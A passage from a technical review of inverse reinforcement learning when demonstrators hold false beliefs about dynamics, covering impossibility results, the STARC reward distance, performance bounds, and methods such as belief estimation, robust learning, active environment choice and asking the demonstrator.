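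A small change to the payoffs makes the problem worse. Suppose the action usually gains 1,100 points but occasionally loses 98,900, and the alternative is worth zero. The demonstrator now thinks the action is worth zero as well, although it is really worth +100. If both signs are reversed, a demonstrator with the same false belief still thinks the action is worth zero, but it is really worth −100. Both demonstrators choose at random between the action and the alternative, so their records look the same, even though one would benefit from always taking the action and the other from never taking it. Any reward the learner returns will therefore be badly wrong for at least one of them.

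Skalse and Abate's proof relies on the fact that if the believed and true dynamics differ for even one action in one state, there is a reward that averages to zero under the beliefs but not under the true dynamics. Adding or subtracting this reward doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour. The theorem applies to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy demonstrators because they all care only about average reward.

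By contrast, Skalse and Abate find that getting the amount of noise wrong is harmless for the last two models. This error multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

### How far apart two rewards are

To state the result precisely, Skalse and Abate need a measure of distance between rewards that is small exactly when planning with one reward instead of the other is safe. The ordinary distance, based on squared differences, doesn't have this property. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which plans are better. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing every sign barely changes the numbers but turns the best plan into the worst.

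Their distance, called STARC, takes three steps:

- From all the rewards that differ only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution, pick the one with the smallest numbers, as measured by the sum of their squares.
- Rescale it to length 1, unless it is zero.
- Do the same for the other reward, then take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that makes every policy equally good is at a distance of 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. A planner that improves its behaviour according to the wrong reward can lose at most a constant multiple of the distance between that reward and the right one.

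By the theorem, a learner with the wrong dynamics cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, however slight the error. This bound comes from the two demonstrators above. Their rewards are at a distance of 1 from each other, so any single answer is at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which would make the two rewards almost unrelated. By their own formula, however, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two such rewards still partly agree, but not enough to rely on one in place of the other.

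The second example is a grid that wraps around at the edges. Every move goes exactly where the demonstrator chooses, but the demonstrator believes the grid is slippery, so that trying to move right leads right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose a step straight right loses 1 point and a diagonal step to the right gains 2, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. The demonstrator expects to gain 1 point on average by trying to move right, so they keep moving right and lose a point every time. A learner that uses the true dynamics will infer that the demonstrator likes moving right.

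In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that a learner with the wrong dynamics is not guaranteed to meet even a weaker standard, in which the learned reward must identify the best policies but may rank all the others wrongly.

### How both results can be true

For their theorem, Skalse and Abate look for a single pair of rewards that breaks the guarantee, while Hong and colleagues' theorem covers only rewards and models that satisfy its assumptions. The bet with two unknown payoffs violates those assumptions because many combinations of payoffs explain the same choices. If the learner already knows the gain is 1,000 and can adjust only the loss, it infers a loss of 109,000 instead of 99,000, an error of about 10%.

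How often the worst case comes up also matters. Suppose the two payoffs in the bet are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, and the demonstrator again believes 0.011 instead of 0.01. The false belief then makes the wrong option look better in only about 1 bet in 3,000. But falls, crashes and house fires are rare and very harmful, and people often risk them for a small regular benefit, so the payoffs don't resemble random draws. A guarantee for typical random rewards would therefore offer little assurance in the cases where a false belief does the most harm.

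The same error can look tiny under one distance and as large as possible under another. For the navigator, crossing the ice is worthwhile if the village is worth more than 3.33. Suppose it is really worth 3.3, and the learner infers 3.4. The squared error is only 0.01, but the learned reward favors crossing over stopping, and since this is the only decision in the task, the STARC distance is 1. The navigator would lose only 0.01 points per trip by acting on the learned reward. STARC measures losses relative to the most that anyone could gain or lose in the task, so it doesn't distinguish between a navigator who barely cares about the choice and one who cares a great deal.

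The same example explains another of Skalse and Abate's theorems, which seems to contradict Hong and colleagues even more directly. Under this theorem, in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to the opposite reward. This happens when a demonstrator is almost indifferent. Ignoring rewards with very small values is not enough to prevent it, because potential shaping can make the values larger without strengthening the demonstrator's preferences.

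### What each side concedes

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using the squared distance and for assuming a unique best reward, an assumption that most real problems violate. They also object to the assumption of strong log-concavity, which they call opaque and mostly unexamined. These criticisms are strongest when the reward has many unknown parameters. In the grid experiments, only the value of the goal was unknown, so uniqueness was a plausible assumption and the squared error was easy to interpret.

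The third criticism is largely fair. Hong and colleagues provide the counterexample on the small grid and argue that many natural biases satisfy the condition. But their experiments show only that reward errors grow with differences in behaviour, and don't show that the log probabilities have the required curvature. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that someone who relied on the bound when the condition failed could get a terrible reward without knowing it. They say they didn't measure how well a planner would perform with the learned reward because, if nothing is known about where the planner will act, some environment will always turn a small disagreement into a large loss.

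Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their result may not hold if the learner can rule out enough rewards in advance. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, so that the rewards for different outcomes can cancel out in expectation under one set of transition probabilities but not another. In their longer paper, they defend this choice by noting that a reward that depends only on the state and action can replace one of these rewards under one set of dynamics, but not under several.

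Ruling out these rewards doesn't always help. In the bet, the gain and the loss could be the rewards of two places the action leads to, and the two demonstrators would still be indistinguishable. A restriction also must not rule out the true reward, which the researcher doesn't know. Skalse and Abate suggest asking instead whether the learned reward is close to the true one with high probability, given some idea of which rewards are likely. They also acknowledge that STARC is a demanding standard and that another distance may allow weaker guarantees.

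### How much worse a planner performs

A learner can also get the reward wrong and still behave well. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound the loss in performance instead of the error in the reward. In their setting, an expert acts in one environment and the learner acts in another, as when a self-driving car learns from someone driving a different car. They compare this learner with one that received demonstrations from its own environment. If Δ_P is now the difference between the two environments, the gap in total reward is at most

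γ R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

The proof relies on a property of maximum causal entropy learners, which try to visit each state as often as the expert did. The reward depends only on the state, so a learner that succeeds earns the same total as the expert. This total equals that of the best plan in whichever environment the demonstrations came from. The loss from using demonstrations from the other environment instead of the learner's own is therefore the difference between the best totals in the two environments, which an earlier theorem bounds.

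Viano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between an action that usually leads to a good state, worth 1 point a turn, and one that always leads to a bad state, worth −1. Suppose the first action fails one time in ten for the expert and never fails for the learner. The learner copies how often the expert visits each state, so it chooses the second action one time in ten. With γ = 0.9, it earns 7.2 points instead of 9, a loss of 1.8. The bound allows a loss of 18, ten times as much, because it has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, but in this example the loss matches it only in growing in proportion to Δ_P.

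In some cases, the learner cannot match how often the expert visits each state. If the first action failed one time in ten for the learner but never for the expert, the learner could not reach the good state as often as the expert. Viano and colleagues prove a condition for an exact match to exist.

Viano and colleagues' expert plans and acts in the same environment, but a demonstrator with false beliefs, such as the walker, plans for one environment and acts in another. The records come from the real world, where the learner also acts, so the learner can always match the walker's visits. If it does, it earns the same reward as the walker and loses the same amount because of the false belief, up to 2.4 points a trip.

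A similar argument limits this loss. Under the demonstrator's false beliefs, the demonstrator's plan has at least as high a value as the truly best plan. Replacing those beliefs with the truth changes the value of each plan by at most Viano and colleagues' bound, so the demonstrator's plan can be worse than the best plan by at most twice that bound. With γ = 0.98 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 4,900 × Δ_P. The values of any two plans differ by at most 100 points here, so the limit is informative only for belief errors below about one percentage point.

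This bound applies to imitation, but it does not limit the error in the learned reward, such as the walker's inflated penalty for a fall, or the harm that error can do when someone uses the reward elsewhere.

One of Viano and colleagues' intermediate results applies unchanged to false beliefs. It bounds how much the choices of two soft-optimal planners can differ if they have the same reward but expect different dynamics. With 5 actions and the same discount factor and rewards, the bound is informative only if Δ_P is below 0.00016, so it is even harder to use than Hong and colleagues' version.

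### Later bounds

More recent work has produced bounds that are closer to the formula for the belief distortion. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers learners that have to estimate the dynamics from limited records. For every reward that fits under the true dynamics, it proves that some reward fits under the estimated dynamics P̂ and differs from the first by at most

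γ Σ_s′ | V(s′) ( P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a) ) |

plus a term for errors in the estimated behaviour. Applied to the commuter's belief about the ferry, the sum is 0.9 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 6) = 5.76, although the actual distortion is only 1.44. The bound is four times too large because it adds up the errors for the two outcomes, when they mostly cancel.

Taking the cancellation into account gives a simple bound for r_L, the reward that combines the true reward with the belief distortion. If true rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and don't depend on the next state, r_L differs from the true reward of any action by at most γ R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.98 and R_max = 1, a belief that is wrong by one percentage point can change an action's reward by up to 0.98, almost as much as the largest reward in the task. This bound is much tighter than one with a constant of 25,000, but it applies only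 to r_L. Other rewards that fit exactly can be much further from the true reward, and a narrow reward class may not include r_L.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the learned reward, but it assumes that the demonstrator and the learner share the same dynamics, so the bound does not cover false beliefs. It divides the error into a part from estimating the demonstrator's choice probabilities and a part from estimating values. More data can reduce both parts, but the distortion from false beliefs would remain.

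In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the false beliefs are the learner's own, because it learns a reward from people's preferences while using an inexact model of the dynamics to estimate what it cannot observe. With suitable settings, the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the error in those estimates, the same slow rate that follows from Hong and colleagues' two bounds.

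*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new dynamics about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. For a demonstrator with false beliefs, r_L could be that nearby reward if the distortion is small. But if the learner watches the demonstrator in several environments, one nearby reward has to explain the behaviour in all of them. For the commuter whose belief about the ferry stays the same all year, r_L differs between the calm season and the flood season.

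## Methods that separate false beliefs from rewards

A false belief and an unusual preference can lead to the same choices, so a learner needs more information to tell them apart. It might use tasks whose goals it already knows, an estimate of how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are, choices made in several environments, or the demonstrator's answers to questions.

### Tasks with known goals

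In the experiment with scrambled controls, Reddy and colleagues' informed learner succeeded because it already had an estimate of the user's beliefs. The estimate came from an algorithm called inverse soft Q-learning, which uses demonstrations of several tasks with known rewards R_i. The algorithm looks for one set of believed dynamics P_b, shared by all the tasks, and a separate function Q_i for each task. It minimises

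−Σ_i Σ_(s,a) log π_i(a|s)

subject to this constraint for every task, state and action:

Q_i(s,a) = E_b [ R_i(s,a,s′) + γ V_i(s′) ]

The sum is over the recorded choices and is small when the soft-optimal policy π_i makes them likely. Minimising it alone would give no information about beliefs, because for any set of choices there is some Q_i that reproduces them. The constraint, the soft Bellman equation, forces each Q_i to follow from the known reward and the shared beliefs. In practice, the algorithm allows small violations and penalises them in proportion to their squares.

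For tasks with continuous states, Reddy and colleagues check the constraint only at randomly sampled points. They also assume the user expects one definite outcome from each action. This assumption fits a user who ignores inertia, but it can't represent a belief like the walker's, that the risk of falling is 10%.

One task with known rewards is rarely enough to identify a user's beliefs about dynamics. Reddy and colleagues warn that the algorithm may conclude that the user expects every action to lead straight to the target. The problem is milder for the commuter, who takes the ferry on 31% of days. Even if the learner knows all the rewards, it can infer only that the commuter expects the next state to be worth 8 on average. The commuter might expect to end up at the downstream landing half the time, or might expect the landing about 30% of the time and a return to the riverbank 50% of the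 time. A second task, such as collecting a parcel from the landing, would distinguish these two beliefs.

The number of tasks needed grows quickly with the size of the map. In the researchers' grid of 49 squares and four buttons, a full table of beliefs has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free probabilities. Each task supplies at most 147 choice probabilities, three per square, so all 49 tasks supply at most 7,203. The estimates still became more accurate as the researchers added tasks. One likely reason is that the simulated user was certain of every outcome, so its beliefs were all probabilities of 0 or 1. Probabilities can't go beyond those limits, which rules out many alternative sets of beliefs.

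Reddy and colleagues also tried keeping the believed dynamics close to the true ones. Their "action intent" prior assumes that whatever the user expects from a button is something that some button really does:

P_b(s′|s,a) = Σ_c P(s′|s,c) f(c|s,a)

Here f(c|s,a) is the probability that a user who presses a in state s expects the effect of c. This reduces the 9,408 unknowns to 588, the most that four tasks can determine. The prior improved the estimates in some tests where the user had the same confusion on every square, but its effect was mixed when the confusion varied between squares.

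The prior works for mixed-up controls because the user's false belief is a rearrangement of real effects. It can't represent the walker's misjudged odds, because the real chance of falling is 1% on the ledge and zero on the road, and no mixture of the two gives the 10% that the walker believes in. An algorithm with this prior and the walker's true reward would fit best by inferring that the walker has the paths mixed up and takes the road expecting the ledge. That inference predicts that the walker takes the road on 92% of trips, close to the recorded 95%, so the fit would give little warning of the mistake.

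Once the learner has estimated the beliefs, it uses them in place of the true dynamics to infer the reward for a new task. Only the error in the estimate then distorts the reward. If the learner estimates that the commuter expects the ferry to go astray 45% of the time, but the commuter actually expects 50%, the false penalty on the ferry is 0.9 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.18 instead of 1.44. An assistant that plans with the inferred reward must switch back to the true dynamics.

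### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* illustrates the difficulty. It calculates the probability of the records by multiplying the probability of each action, which depends on the reward and the believed dynamics, by the probability of each outcome, which depends only on the true dynamics. Recorded outcomes therefore give no information about beliefs unless the learner assumes some link between the believed and true dynamics.

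The paper's experiments set the expert's beliefs equal to the true dynamics, which is the strongest possible link between the two. A simulated expert crosses a landscape based on a satellite image, where moves succeed 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. If the expert goes around a forest, the learner can infer that forests are hard to cross, even if the records contain few attempts. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than the two standard algorithms tested against it, and what it learned transferred better to a second map.

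The same reasoning would fail in a new way for the traveller who thinks the door is locked. The records contain no attempts to open the door, so the learner could explain the traveller's route by inferring that the door is locked. It might then infer the correct reward, with no false penalty on the door. But its map would now include the traveller's false belief, and an assistant using that map would never suggest the door.

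Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the strength of the link adjustable. Their learner chooses a reward and believed dynamics to maximise the average, over all recorded steps, of

log π(a|s) + λ log P_b(s′|s,a)

The researcher sets λ according to how accurate they think the expert's beliefs are. At λ = 0, the recorded outcomes do not constrain the beliefs. When λ is very large, the beliefs have to match the recorded outcomes.

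The effect of λ in the commuter example depends on whether the learner can also change the reward. The table uses the three values of λ that Wei and colleagues tried in a small grid.

| λ | Believed chance that the ferry goes astray, if the learner knows all the rewards | False ferry penalty, if the learner may also adjust that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 1.44 |
| 10 | 14% | 1.44 |

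With known rewards, the learner has to compromise between the 50% that best explains the commuter's choices and the 10% in the records. A learner that can also adjust the ferry penalty doesn't have to compromise, because it can fit the choices perfectly with any belief it attributes to the commuter. Even a tiny λ then makes it choose the accurate belief and infer the whole false penalty again. At λ = 0, every belief fits equally well, and the reward for taking the ferry could be anything from −1.8 to +1.8. This prior can therefore help to uncover a false belief only if something else restricts the reward.

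Wei and colleagues had a different purpose. They wanted a policy that works well when the learner has a fixed set of records and can't try anything out for itself, and a large λ is useful for that. They show that the discounted log probability of the expert's choices has three parts:

(reward on the recorded trips) − (value of the learner's own plan) + (average of γ E_b V − γ E_P V)

The last part is the belief distortion, averaged over the recorded trips. With a large λ, the beliefs match the recorded outcomes and this part is close to zero, so Wei and colleagues drop it. The learner then maximises what is left, partly by minimising the value of its own plan. It can do this by predicting the worst outcome for any action whose outcome isn't in the records. The resulting policy stays near familiar situations because the learner predicts bad results elsewhere.

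Dropping the last part also means assuming that the expert has no false beliefs about anything in the records. That is reasonable for a skilled expert, but it makes the learner treat the commuter's mistake about the ferry as a preference.

In the small grid, an expert who knew the true dynamics walked to one corner. With a weak prior (λ = 0.001), the learner's model of the expert's beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and it assigned high rewards to squares far from the corner. Larger values of λ reduced both errors. A weak prior can therefore lead the learner to attribute false beliefs to an expert who doesn't hold them. Wei and colleagues' two algorithms also beat the alternatives in six of nine tests with simulated running, hopping and walking robots. All these tests used competent experts, and the researchers leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

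### Limits on the size of the mistake

A researcher who can't describe the demonstrator's dynamics may still be able to guess how far they differ from the learner's. Viano and colleagues use such a guess to train a player against an opponent. At each step, the player chooses the move with probability α, and otherwise the opponent chooses the worst one available. The algorithm finds the best policy for each side, calculates how often their combined play visits each state, and adjusts the reward until these frequencies match the demonstrator's. It then keeps only the player's policy.

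In the example where the good action fails one time in ten for the expert but never for the learner, the standard learner lost 1.8 points. With α = 0.9, the opponent accounts for the failures, so the player can choose the good action every time and the loss disappears.

Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with random movement on up to 20% of the expert's steps and up to 10% of the learner's. The standard learner did worse as the two environments became more different, while the robust learner stayed close to the performance of a planner that knew the true reward. The robust learner was slightly too cautious when the expert's environment had little random movement. The main results show only the best of the four values the researchers tried for α, which sets how large a role the opponent plays. Picking the best value this way requires knowing the true reward. If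 the opponent's role is too small, the robust learner also does worse as the environments differ more, but too large a role does less harm.

The experts in these tests had accurate beliefs. If the demonstrator's beliefs are false, attributing bad outcomes to an opponent increases the error in the learned reward. Suppose the opponent takes over on 4% of the walker's trips. The learned reward penalizes the ledge, so the opponent forces the player onto it. To match a walker who takes the road on 95% of trips, the player must take it on 99% of the trips it controls, which requires raising the false ledge penalty from 5.4 to about 7.5. If the opponent takes over on 5% of trips, no penalty is large enough.

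In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the researcher sets an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by acting suboptimally. The learner then keeps every reward function under which no demonstrator loses more than their limit. This requires no model of beliefs or noise. If the limits are high enough, the true reward function is always among those kept, which most reward learners can't guarantee when the demonstrator has false beliefs.

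The walker actually loses an average of 2.3 points a trip. If the researcher gives the learner that figure and only the ledge penalty is unknown, the learner cannot rule out any penalty from about 0 to 51. This range includes the true value of 0 but is too wide to be much use. Adding a second walker, who knows the odds and loses at most 0.2 points, narrows it to between 0 and 2.6. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never widens the range, and that a varied enough group can narrow it greatly even if none of them is close to optimal.

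The method relies on the declared limits being correct. If the researcher assumes that the first walker loses at most 1 point, the learner rules out every ledge penalty below 1.35, including the true one. To know how much reward an agent loses by acting on a false belief, the researcher would already need to know a lot about the reward.

### Changing the environment

Cao and colleagues' proof that two environments can identify the reward assumes that the demonstrator plans with the right probabilities in both. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, makes the same assumption and lets the learner choose which environments to use. Letting the learner choose is practical when the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect, as in a driving simulator.

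The learner first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much the demonstrator's best behaviour in each environment would change if the reward were slightly different. It requests the next demonstration in the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward whose estimates are most uncertain.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial cycling did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave the other squares open, an expert who knows this moves at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. A demonstrator who wrongly expects a gap in the wall would walk up to the wall and stay nearby, and the learner would mistake those squares for goals.

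The locked door example shows how a false belief can defeat this approach. Suppose the learner can change the length of the road. When the road takes 7 steps, the traveller's choice to take it implies a penalty of more than 4 on the 3-step door route. If the learner lengthens the road to 12 steps and the traveller still takes it, the implied penalty rises to more than 9. With a 30-step road, the same choice implies a penalty of more than 27. The traveller brings the same false belief to each new environment, so the demonstrations meant to test the penalty make it look larger.

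The paper extends its guarantees to imperfect experts by adding an error proportional to the reward the expert loses. The traveller loses 27 points a trip on the 30-step road, so the guarantee is weakest there, even though that environment seemed the most informative.

A change that the demonstrator can see is more useful. If someone props the door open, the traveller goes through it, which implies a penalty of less than 4. The door leads to the same place as before, so a learner that assumes accurate beliefs can't explain both choices with one reward, which is good evidence of a false belief.

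### Asking and teaching

If the learner can interact with the demonstrator, it can also ask for the demonstrations it needs. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a mug and concentrates so hard on keeping it upright that they forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop varies more than it would if the person were paying attention to it, the robot says it is uncertain about this distance and asks for more demonstrations.

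Merker and colleagues tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm. Naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got slightly worse when the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance, or first showed people what it had learned. The researchers chose the neglected feature themselves, so the study tested whether the request helps people, not whether the robot can detect which feature they neglected.

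The study concerned neglected features, and its method would probably miss a false belief about dynamics because such beliefs often make behaviour consistent. The pilot who overestimates thrust stops short at the same point every time, so the robot would treat the stopping point as deliberate and not ask about it. Even if it did ask, the pilot would stop there again.

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) measured false beliefs, but these were about how a robot learns. Participants taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. Before each lesson, they wrote down what they meant to teach. A language model compared this with what the robot had learned, and the mismatch score was the share of newly learned concepts that the person hadn't intended. If the robot learned nothing,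 the score was 1.

The study divided its 150 participants into three equal groups. Those who received feedback based on the mismatch score taught the robot 81% of what it needed to know, compared with 73% for those who heard only whether the robot had learned something and 68% for those with no such feedback. But the first group did not agree more strongly that they had a correct mental model of the robot's learning. Their average rating was 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 for the other groups, so it isn't clear that they understood the robot better.

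A similar score could measure false beliefs about dynamics. If the user in the corridor wrote down where they expected each button press to take them, their answers would immediately reveal the swapped buttons. For a skill like catching a ball, people's answers would be no more reliable than their drawings of the ball's path.

Tian and colleagues' experiment with a drifting robot arm came closer to correcting false beliefs about dynamics, but it measured neither people's beliefs nor their rewards.

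If teaching works, the learner may not need to estimate the false belief. It can record the walker's choices before and after putting up the sign with the true odds. If the walker believes the sign and nothing else has changed, the ledge's value inferred from those choices rises by 5.4, the size of the belief distortion.
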